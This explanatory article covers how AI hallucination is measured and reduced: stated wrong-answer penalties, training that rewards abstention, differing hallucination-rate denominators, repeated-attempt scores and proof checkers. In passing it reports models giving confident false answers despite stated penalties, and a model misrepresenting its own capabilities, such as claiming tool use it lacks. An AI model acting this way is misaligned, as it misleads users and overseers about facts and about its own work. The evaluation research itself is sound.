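### Stating the penalty in the question

Researchers had already built separate tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think these have too little influence compared with the main leaderboards. They propose adding the scoring rule to each question in the main benchmarks, an approach they call an *open rubric*. For example, a model could be instructed to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because it will earn one point for a correct answer, lose three for a wrong one, and get zero for "I don't know". Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and zero for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. To measure ordinary accuracy, evaluators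 would instruct the model to make its best guess.

They want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer because no single penalty suits every use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but inventing the weight limit of a lift could be dangerous. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every value by adjusting how readily it answers. Otherwise, a model that guesses freely will score best at some values and a more cautious one at others.

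Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to compare Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with modified versions that answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the modification reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% in Gemini's case, so a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the modification raised all four models' scores, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

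They also report improvements with a stated penalty of zero. These are less impressive than they sound, because the modification was effectively a different one in that condition. The modified version chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

The unmodified models also adjusted somewhat to the rubric. With a penalty of 1, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still guessed too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

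*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found even less response to stated penalties in a larger experiment. It tested 11 leading models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of questions: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), MedQA (1,273 medical exam questions) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). Every prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know". In four of the five conditions, the prompt also stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and told the model to maximise its expected reward. There were 165 runs in total.

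A penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only for a model that is more than 99% confident. Even so, the models still almost never abstained on GSM8K, and the share of wrong answers hardly changed. On MedQA, they never abstained in about 70,000 responses, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 25, a model that answers 94% of questions correctly and 6% wrongly averages −0.56 points per question, so it would score higher by abstaining on every question.

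On GPQA, by contrast, GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that harder questions make uncertainty easier for the models to detect. That could also explain why the four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment responded more strongly to penalties, since SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts. Those models were also mostly newer, and the instructions were worded differently. Mohamadi and colleagues stated the points but left the models to work out the confidence threshold.

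A wrong answer in such a test isn't always a sign of overconfidence. In one GSM8K problem, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah. His salary then rises by 40%, hers increases "simultaneously", and the task is to find their new total. DeepSeek-V3 noticed the ambiguity, wrote that "I don't know" was safest given the five-point penalty, and then answered $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues rightly present this as a failure to act on uncertainty. But $99,076.92 is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%, so the answer key may be wrong, and a model can't foresee such errors however well it knows its own limits.

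### Rewarding abstention during training

If stating a penalty has only a limited effect, applying one during training might do more. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult competition mathematics. Each copy received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer, and the size of the penalty differed between copies.

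Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a simpler reward. A program searched a store of web pages for evidence, and the model got 1 point if nothing in its response contradicted what the program found, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore got the same reward as a correct answer. To stop the model from always abstaining, they also penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

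In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in the version shown below, 0.3 for abstaining. The table compares each model with one that received neither a reward for abstaining nor a penalty for errors.

| Experiment | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained after training |
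|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues, penalty 1 | Mathematics | 88.5% → 87.6% | 11.4% → 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, penalty 10 | Mathematics | 88.5% → 62.9% | 11.4% → 2.8% | 34.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Short factual questions (PopQA) | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 55.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 27.5% |
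| Jha and colleagues | Medicine | 67.5% → 48.0% | 32.5% → 10.3% | 41.0% |

Wrong answers fell in every case, but the loss of correct answers varied a lot. With a penalty of 1, Mohamadi and colleagues' model avoided almost half its errors and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points but correct answers by about 25 points. Jha and colleagues' model lost nearly as many correct answers as it avoided wrong ones. Their test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by several points.

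The model gave fewer correct answers after training, but it had not necessarily lost knowledge. When Chen and colleagues required it to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, rising from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. Its average score on ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and programming, held steady. In biographies, the average number of claims it made fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the reduction was mostly in false claims.

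These methods can also leave a model that always abstains or one that never does. Jha and colleagues' other model, the smaller Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every medical question when abstaining earned 0.3 points. On open-ended mathematics, it almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no such answers to reward, and the model never abstained afterward. When Jha and colleagues first showed it examples in which "I don't know" was the answer, errors fell from 54% to 26%, but correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

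Yin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried to undo the damage in their tool experiment. When no tool was available, the model failed 90.2% of the time, and telling it not to use tools it didn't have reduced this only to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest responses over invented ones reduced the failure rate to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

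Open rubrics rely on a single model adjusting to whatever penalty the question states. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the applicable one in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across models each trained on a single penalty. A model that adjusts fully to the stated penalty is therefore possible in principle, but their training method did not produce one.

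### Incentives and the falling error rates of 2026

Ravikumar wrote in September 2026 that post-training for honesty has made deployed models better at abstaining, while the dominant benchmarks still give no credit for it. His examples are rather old, and several no longer distinguish the best models from one another. If he is broadly right, though, part of the incentive account does not easily explain the improvement.

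That account combines a claim about models with a claim about companies. The claim about models is that they guess because training rewards guessing. The training experiments support this well, at least for small models, because changing the reward changed how often the models guessed. Chen and colleagues' result is especially strong evidence, since their model made far fewer errors with no gain in knowledge.

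One claim is that public leaderboards lead companies to reward guessing. If error rates fell while the leaderboards stayed the same, companies must have had other reasons to discourage guessing, such as customer complaints. In 2025, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already ranked a wrong answer below no answer. Companies that compete on the same leaderboards also seem to have made different choices about guessing. The website Live in the Future lists spring 2026 results on AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 86% of the questions it failed to get right, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

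Kalai and colleagues could reply that tests like AA-Omniscience already change incentives, and that errors would have fallen faster if the main leaderboards had changed too. Both points are hard to check from error rates alone, because a model can make fewer errors by abstaining more, knowing more or searching the web, and only a rise in abstention would point to incentives. Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards report correct, wrong and abstained answers separately, which would make these causes much easier to distinguish.

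## What a hallucination rate counts

In September 2026, two organisations published hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a rate of 4.2%. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests other companies' models, measured 51%. Both reported a large improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate was 12.2% in OpenAI's test and 92% in Artificial Analysis's.

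Both rates can be right, because the two tests posed different questions and may also have divided the errors by different totals.

### Three rates from the same answers

GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA (22 right, 26 wrong and 52 abstentions per hundred questions) give three different rates:

- **26%** is the share of all questions that it answered wrongly (26 out of 100). Kalai and colleagues call this the rate of hallucination. A company could use it to estimate how many false answers it would get from a hundred similar questions.
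- **54%** is the share of its answers that were wrong (26 out of 48). This matters most to a user who has just received an answer and wonders whether to trust it.
- **33%** is the share of wrong answers among the questions that it failed to answer correctly (26 out of 78). It measures how readily the model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer.

Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so its hallucination rates are always at least as high as the share of all questions answered wrongly.

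### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind the 51%. At launch in November 2025, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the county that contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

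The model gets no documents or tools, so it has to answer from memory. Its instructions state that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. They don't specify how much better, so they fall short of the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues propose.

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, compares each response with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

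| Grade | Symbol | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | c | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | p | 25 |
| Incorrect | i | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | a | The model says that it isn't certain of the value |

Artificial Analysis calculates three measures from the number of responses with each grade:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

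The net score runs from −100 to 100, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. A model that abstained on every question would score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

The line between partial and incorrect answers is not always clear. In one example from the grader's instructions, the reference answer for a version of NumPy, a software library, is "1.5.0". The grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect because it is incomplete, although rounding 24.8 to 25 earns a partial grade. Some responses counted as hallucinations may therefore be imprecise rather than invented.

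### Two leading models in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, the new version has 3,000 questions and each model is run once. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

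On 1 November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at about 4% compared with Carbon's 11%, but was not among the top three on net score.

These figures are enough to estimate how often each model was wrong. Fable's net score is its 68 correct answers per hundred questions minus its wrong ones, so it gave about 22 wrong answers. It declined or partially answered the other 10. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 22/32, or 69%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 65% and 73%.

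For Carbon, the page gives the net score and the hallucination rate. If C is the share of questions it answered correctly, the share it answered wrongly is 0.11 × (1 − C), and the difference between the two is 0.54:

C − 0.11 × (1 − C) = 0.54

Solving this gives a C of about 0.59, so out of every 100 questions, Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and did not fully answer the other 36.

The table compares these estimates with similar ones for two models from the 2025 launch. The percentages come from the unrounded values.

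| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original | 16 | 22 | 62 | 58% | 26% |
| Grok 4, original | 39 | 39 | 22 | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 36 | 7% | 11% |

About three-quarters of Fable's answers are true, but a reader who sees its hallucination rate of 69% might think that most are false. The choice of denominator can also change which model looks better. Haiku's hallucination rate was much lower than Grok 4's, but a larger share of Haiku's answers were wrong. Haiku declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it could answer so few that its wrong answers still outnumbered its correct ones.

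This rate can also rise when a model learns something. If Fable learned the answer to one of the ten questions it had not fully answered, it would still give 22 wrong answers, but the denominator would shrink from 32 to 31 and its hallucination rate would rise to 71%. Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In this example, the higher hallucination rate would cancel out the credit for the extra correct answer.

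The same denominator has the advantage, though, that a tester can't make a model's rate look better by adding questions the model is certain to get right, because the calculation excludes correct answers. Adding such questions would lower the other two rates.

Which of the two 2026 models is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Fable leads 68 points to 59. If each wrong answer loses three points, the penalty that corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Fable drops to about 2 and Carbon to about 45. This assumes that neither model would answer differently if its instructions included the penalty.

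The results page also lists Fable with a "fallback", a second Claude model that answers some questions in its place. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, the fallback answered 9% of the questions.

### Does general ability predict factual reliability?

In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it would do on their test. They measured general ability with the Intelligence Index, which then combined ten other benchmarks. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the index but hallucinated often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a higher net score on the test than several newer models that beat it on the index. Among models whose size was public, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less.

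The finding still holds for hallucination rates. In September 2026, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the Intelligence Index with 53 points. Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, and Fable's was about 73%, calculated from its accuracy of 67% and net score of 43 on the original test. GPT-5.6 Sol was only six points behind them on the index but had a rate of 92%. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed that month was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably abstained on nearly everything.

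General ability is a better guide to the net score, because a model that knows more answers gains points even if it guesses on the rest. Artificial Analysis attributed Fable 5's net score to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate. But the Intelligence Index now includes AA-Omniscience, so some of the agreement between their scores is automatic.

### Counting claims in a conversation

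Many people ask chatbots for explanations rather than single facts, and one explanation can contain dozens of claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-turn conversations. The researchers wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model reads each reply and asks a follow-up question. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims.

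An automated judge, which uses GPT-5-mini, then extracts the claims with citations, searches for their sources and reads the relevant passages, including those in PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The hallucination rate is the number of such claims divided by the number of claims the judge could check.

One hallucination that Fan and colleagues describe is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change over time. A judge that checked only whether the cited paper existed would have missed the error.

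HalluHard's definition is both broader and narrower than the one in AA-Omniscience. It counts a true statement with an invented source as a hallucination but leaves uncited false statements out of the calculation. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by citing sources only for the claims it was surest of.

The overall averages also mix two denominators, claims and whole replies. Programming replies seldom cite sources, so the judge assesses each reply as a whole and looks for software packages or functions that don't exist. One invented function makes the whole reply count as a hallucination, while one invented detail in a medical reply affects only one claim among many.

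To check the judge, two postgraduate students assessed just over 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. The judge matched the students' consensus on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An older automated method that reads only short search extracts matched the consensus 81.8% of the time. The sample is small and covers only one of the four subjects, but it suggests the choice of grader could shift a hallucination rate by several percentage points.

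### What web search changes

The AA-Omniscience test excludes search because models need some knowledge to search well. Its announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting models to other software. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. This is a good reason to measure memory separately, but the resulting rates do not apply to a chatbot that can look things up.

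Other testers have measured the same models with and without search. Two OpenAI charts from 2025, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, cover three sets of prompts that ask for long factual answers. Graders in such tests usually split each answer into separate claims, as in HalluHard.

| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
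| LongFact, concepts | GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | GPT-5-thinking | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | GPT-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced the rate in every row. In HalluHard, it also reversed the ranking of the two models, so a buyer who looked only at the results without search could have picked the worse model for a product with search.

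The rates on HalluHard are far higher than on the other tests, even with search. Fan and colleagues point out that tests such as LongFact mostly cover topics that are well documented online. They wanted questions that would stay hard for a model with search, so they asked about specialised subjects. Half of their research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Search often leads a model to the right source, but the model may still attribute details to the source that it doesn't contain. The models also made more errors in later turns, when they could build on their own earlier mistakes.

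Short factual questions are much easier to look up. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search on SimpleQA. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions or reference answers are thought to be faulty, so that score leaves little room for improvement.

Other tests give the model the documents instead of having it find them. In a summarising test, the grader checks only whether the document supports the summary. If a report gives the wrong date for a meeting, a summary that repeats the date passes, and one that silently corrects it fails. Fan and colleagues argue that such tests partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to use only the supplied text. A low hallucination rate on these tests is good evidence about summarising, but weak evidence about whether the model invents facts when it has no document to work from.

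Supplied documents can also be used to check more complex work, as in Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis. Graders compare each piece of work with the documents for its task. A piece that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Because the test scores each piece as a whole, one material hallucination has the same effect as ten.

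### OpenAI's figures for its own models

A model's hallucination rate depends on whether claims or responses are counted. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in December 2025 on thousands of prompts that it designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Longer responses widen this gap. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with 20 claims would contain at least one error about 15% of the time.

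OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. It measures how often a response contains any error and how often the model repeats the error that the user reported. OpenAI says that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were likely to cause hallucinations. If Sol made some of the reported errors, the selection would also favour Astra, since Sol had already failed those cases.

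The 4.2% in the announcement comes from a separate "internal hallucination benchmark", which OpenAI lists under alignment rather than knowledge. The benchmark may not test facts about the world. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, and 12.2% is almost three times 4.2%. OpenAI does not say whether both comparisons come from the same test. If they do, a typical error would be a claim to have used a tool that the model doesn't have.

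The figure was also unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publication, then back to 4.2%. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That is plausible, but a change of about two points more than halved Astra's rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much of the change was due to chance.

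### The details that a rate needs

To interpret a hallucination rate, a reader needs to know how the testers chose the questions, what tools the model had, whether it could decline to answer, who or what graded the answers, and what the denominator was. The table gives these details for three of the tests.

| | AA-Omniscience | HalluHard | OpenAI's test on reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Difficult facts with short answers | Specialised questions with follow-ups | Conversations in which earlier models made errors |
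| Tools | None | Separate results with and without search | Not stated |
| Abstention | Instructions encourage it | Only cited claims count | Not stated |
| Grader | A language model with a reference answer | A language model that searches for the sources | Not stated |
| Denominator | Questions not answered correctly | Claims the judge could check, or whole replies for programming | Responses |

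If a tester publishes how many answers received each grade, readers can calculate whichever rate they need, but they can't use those counts to correct for the choice of questions. None of these three tests uses a representative sample of what people ask, so none can show how often an ordinary user will receive a false statement.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between subjects. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. Claude led the overall ranking, but a hospital choosing among the three would have done better to look at the health scores.

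## Best attempt, typical attempt and every attempt

Artificial Analysis runs each model only once on the current version of AA-Omniscience. One run is enough to estimate how often a model is right, but not to tell whether it would answer the same question correctly again. Testers have to repeat each question to find that out. They can then score the model on its best attempt, on its average attempt, or on whether every attempt succeeds.

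### Three ways of counting

Let *p* be the probability that a model succeeds on one attempt at a task. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the three usual measures are:

- pass@1 = p, the chance of success on a single attempt
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed

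The table applies them to a strong model that succeeds 97% of the time and a weak one that succeeds 20% of the time.

| Attempts | Strong model, at least one success | Strong model, every attempt | Weak model, at least one success | Weak model, every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 89% | 59% | 0.2% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 61% | 97% | almost 0% |

The strong model is nearly certain to succeed at least once in four attempts but has only a 61% chance of succeeding sixteen times in a row. The weak model has a 97% chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts. If one company reported pass@1 for the strong model and another reported pass@16 for the weak one, the models would look equally good.

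The right measure depends on how the model is used. A mathematician looking for a proof needs the model to succeed only once, and so does someone who keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies. A company that uses a model to read thousands of invoices without supervision needs it to succeed every time.

Attempts at the same question are seldom independent in practice, because some questions are harder for a model than others. Two models could both answer 97% of questions correctly but differ in where they err. One might have a 3% chance of error on every question, while the other always gets the same 3% of questions wrong and the rest right. The first would answer 61% of the questions correctly sixteen times in a row, and the second 97%. Retrying a failed question would nearly always correct the first model's error but never the second's. Comparing a measured pass^k with p^k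 therefore shows whether a model's errors are scattered across questions or concentrated in some of them.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure both the best attempt and every attempt. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with a starting question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue, blue).

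The strictest score is *family pass^4*, which Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The researchers ran each prompt six times, and the models could not search the web or run code.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out a standard way to estimate a four-attempt score from six attempts. Six attempts contain 15 possible sets of four. If a model succeeded on five of the six, 5 of the 15 sets contain no failure, so its estimated pass^4 on that prompt is one-third. If Kelly and colleagues used this method, a model that made a single mistake in a family's 24 answers would lose two-thirds of its credit for the family.

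The study tested 18 models. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each solved every family at least once. But when every answer in a family had to be correct, they passed only 85.8% of families on average. Their scores ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which led AA-Omniscience in November, to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7%. The weakest model passed 18.6% of families, although it solved at least 98.5% of them on one or more attempts. With only 136 families, a score near 92% could be off by up to about 4.5 points in either direction.

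These scores are well above what independent errors would produce. Astra was correct on 97.8% of single attempts, so if its errors were independent, it would score about 70% (0.978^16) when all 16 attempts must be correct. It actually scored 92.4%. Across the top five, independent errors would give scores between 52% and 72%.

Astra's errors must therefore be concentrated. An error rate of 2.2% means an average of 0.35 wrong answers per set of 16. Only 7.6% of the sets contain any error, so those sets average 0.35/0.076 wrong answers, or between four and five. If the errors were independent, 30% of the sets would contain an error, with an average of only 1.2 each. Four or five errors could mean that the model nearly always misreads one variant, or that it sometimes misreads all four. Concentrated errors are better for users than scattered ones, because a few trials on their own tasks would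 expose most of the weak spots.

Many of the weak spots involve images. Image prompts make up 58% of the exam, but errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so wrong answers were at least about twice as common on image prompts as on text prompts. Misjudged positions, directions and paths alone account for 31%, according to Rojas. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

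### What the exam cannot estimate

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if it had produced an absurd-looking failure, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions. The five models on the test panel, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, made a total of 20 attempts at each question, and a single failure was enough for the question to qualify. If every model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the question would qualify 46% of the time. If the chance were 99.9%, it would qualify only 2% of the time. The filter removes most of the questions that models almost never get wrong, which probably include a large share of the simple questions people ask.

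The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people tried each starting question, and the researchers kept it only if at least three answered correctly. Faisal reports that these people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time, though their errors are probably concentrated too. The selection favoured people, since it removed questions that many of them found hard and kept questions that models had failed.

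The private prompts make the scores more trustworthy in another respect. Only 112 of the 544 prompts are public, so developers can't train their models on most of the answers.

### How a checker turns many attempts into one result

Repeated attempts are far more useful when there is a way to check which ones succeeded. Lean checks mathematical proofs, so a system can keep generating proofs until Lean accepts one.

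Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one. The checker lets the system return that proof if it finds one and abstain otherwise. With such a high pass@k, the system usually returns a proof, and it never returns an invalid one, even though the model is wrong 99% of the time.

This works only if the checker almost never accepts a wrong attempt. If it accepts all correct attempts and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

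p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, this share is 100% when *f* is zero, 91% when *f* is 0.1% and 50% when *f* is 1%. A model that succeeds less often therefore needs a stricter checker.

Software developers use test suites in much the same way. They run a program on prepared inputs and reject it if any output is wrong. But a test suite covers only the cases the developers thought of, so some faulty programs pass. Lean checks proofs much more strictly. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the theorem people meant to prove. Mathematicians have to check this themselves, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

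In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any method for solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proof, so readers can accept it without knowing how many attempts failed. The same applies to another 2026 result that Kelly and colleagues cite, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and which OpenAI's AI helped with.

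A collection of verified successes isn't enough to calculate a success rate, though. For the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, we would also need to know how many problems its system attempted. A fixed set of problems gives a better idea of how often models succeed. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model in a June 2026 test of research-level mathematics got six or seven of ten problems right. Someone who trusted every answer from that model could have accepted three or four bad proofs. Models have improved a great deal since June, but users still need a way to tell good proofs from bad ones.

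A chatbot's answer about a court case doesn't go through such a filter. If a lawyer asks which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas case, the lawyer sees the chatbot's first answer, whether it is right or invented. Asking again doesn't help much unless the lawyer can tell which answer is correct, and a lawyer who looks up the case to check no longer needs the chatbot's answer.

Agreement between attempts can serve as a weak check, as it did for the modified models in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment. But it catches only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree, and the concentrated errors in Humanity's First Exam suggest that repeated mistakes are common.

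### The same question on different days

A chatbot that gives a good answer today may give a worse one tomorrow. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results. Staff assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency. To be consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer over time and when the wording of the question changed.

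Some answers changed from one day to another. The report describes clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. However, the models were accurate and reliable on many of the questions, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones.

A chatbot has to be both consistent and correct to be reliable, and some of the other errors would not show up as inconsistency. Several models presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and a model could repeat that mistake every day for ten weeks.

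Answers can also change over time for reasons other than chance, since a company may update its model or a search may return new pages. Full Fact describes an example from another analysis, in which Grok falsely claimed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published a fact check, Grok corrected the error but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. The fact check may well have caused the correction, but it can hardly explain the second error.

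Kelly and colleagues repeated their questions under fixed conditions, so their results show how much a model's answers vary on their own. Full Fact's daily questions are closer to what users experience but make it harder to identify why an answer changed.

### Long tasks and the hazard model

Sometimes a single attempt contains many steps that all have to succeed. If a model has a 97% chance of completing each step and can't recover from an error, its chance of finishing falls below one-half at 23 steps. Rojas warns that the small error rates in Humanity's First Exam could compound in this way when models work unsupervised.

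METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how well models perform as tasks get longer. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same ones. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the *80% time horizon* is the shorter time at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both refer to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it.

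*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the best public models have reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A simple theory links the two horizons. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, have a *constant hazard rate*: the risk of a fatal error is the same for every minute that a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

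S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Ord compares *h* to the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours completes half of 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 32-hour tasks. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives a *t* of about 0.32*h*, so its 80% horizon is about five hours.

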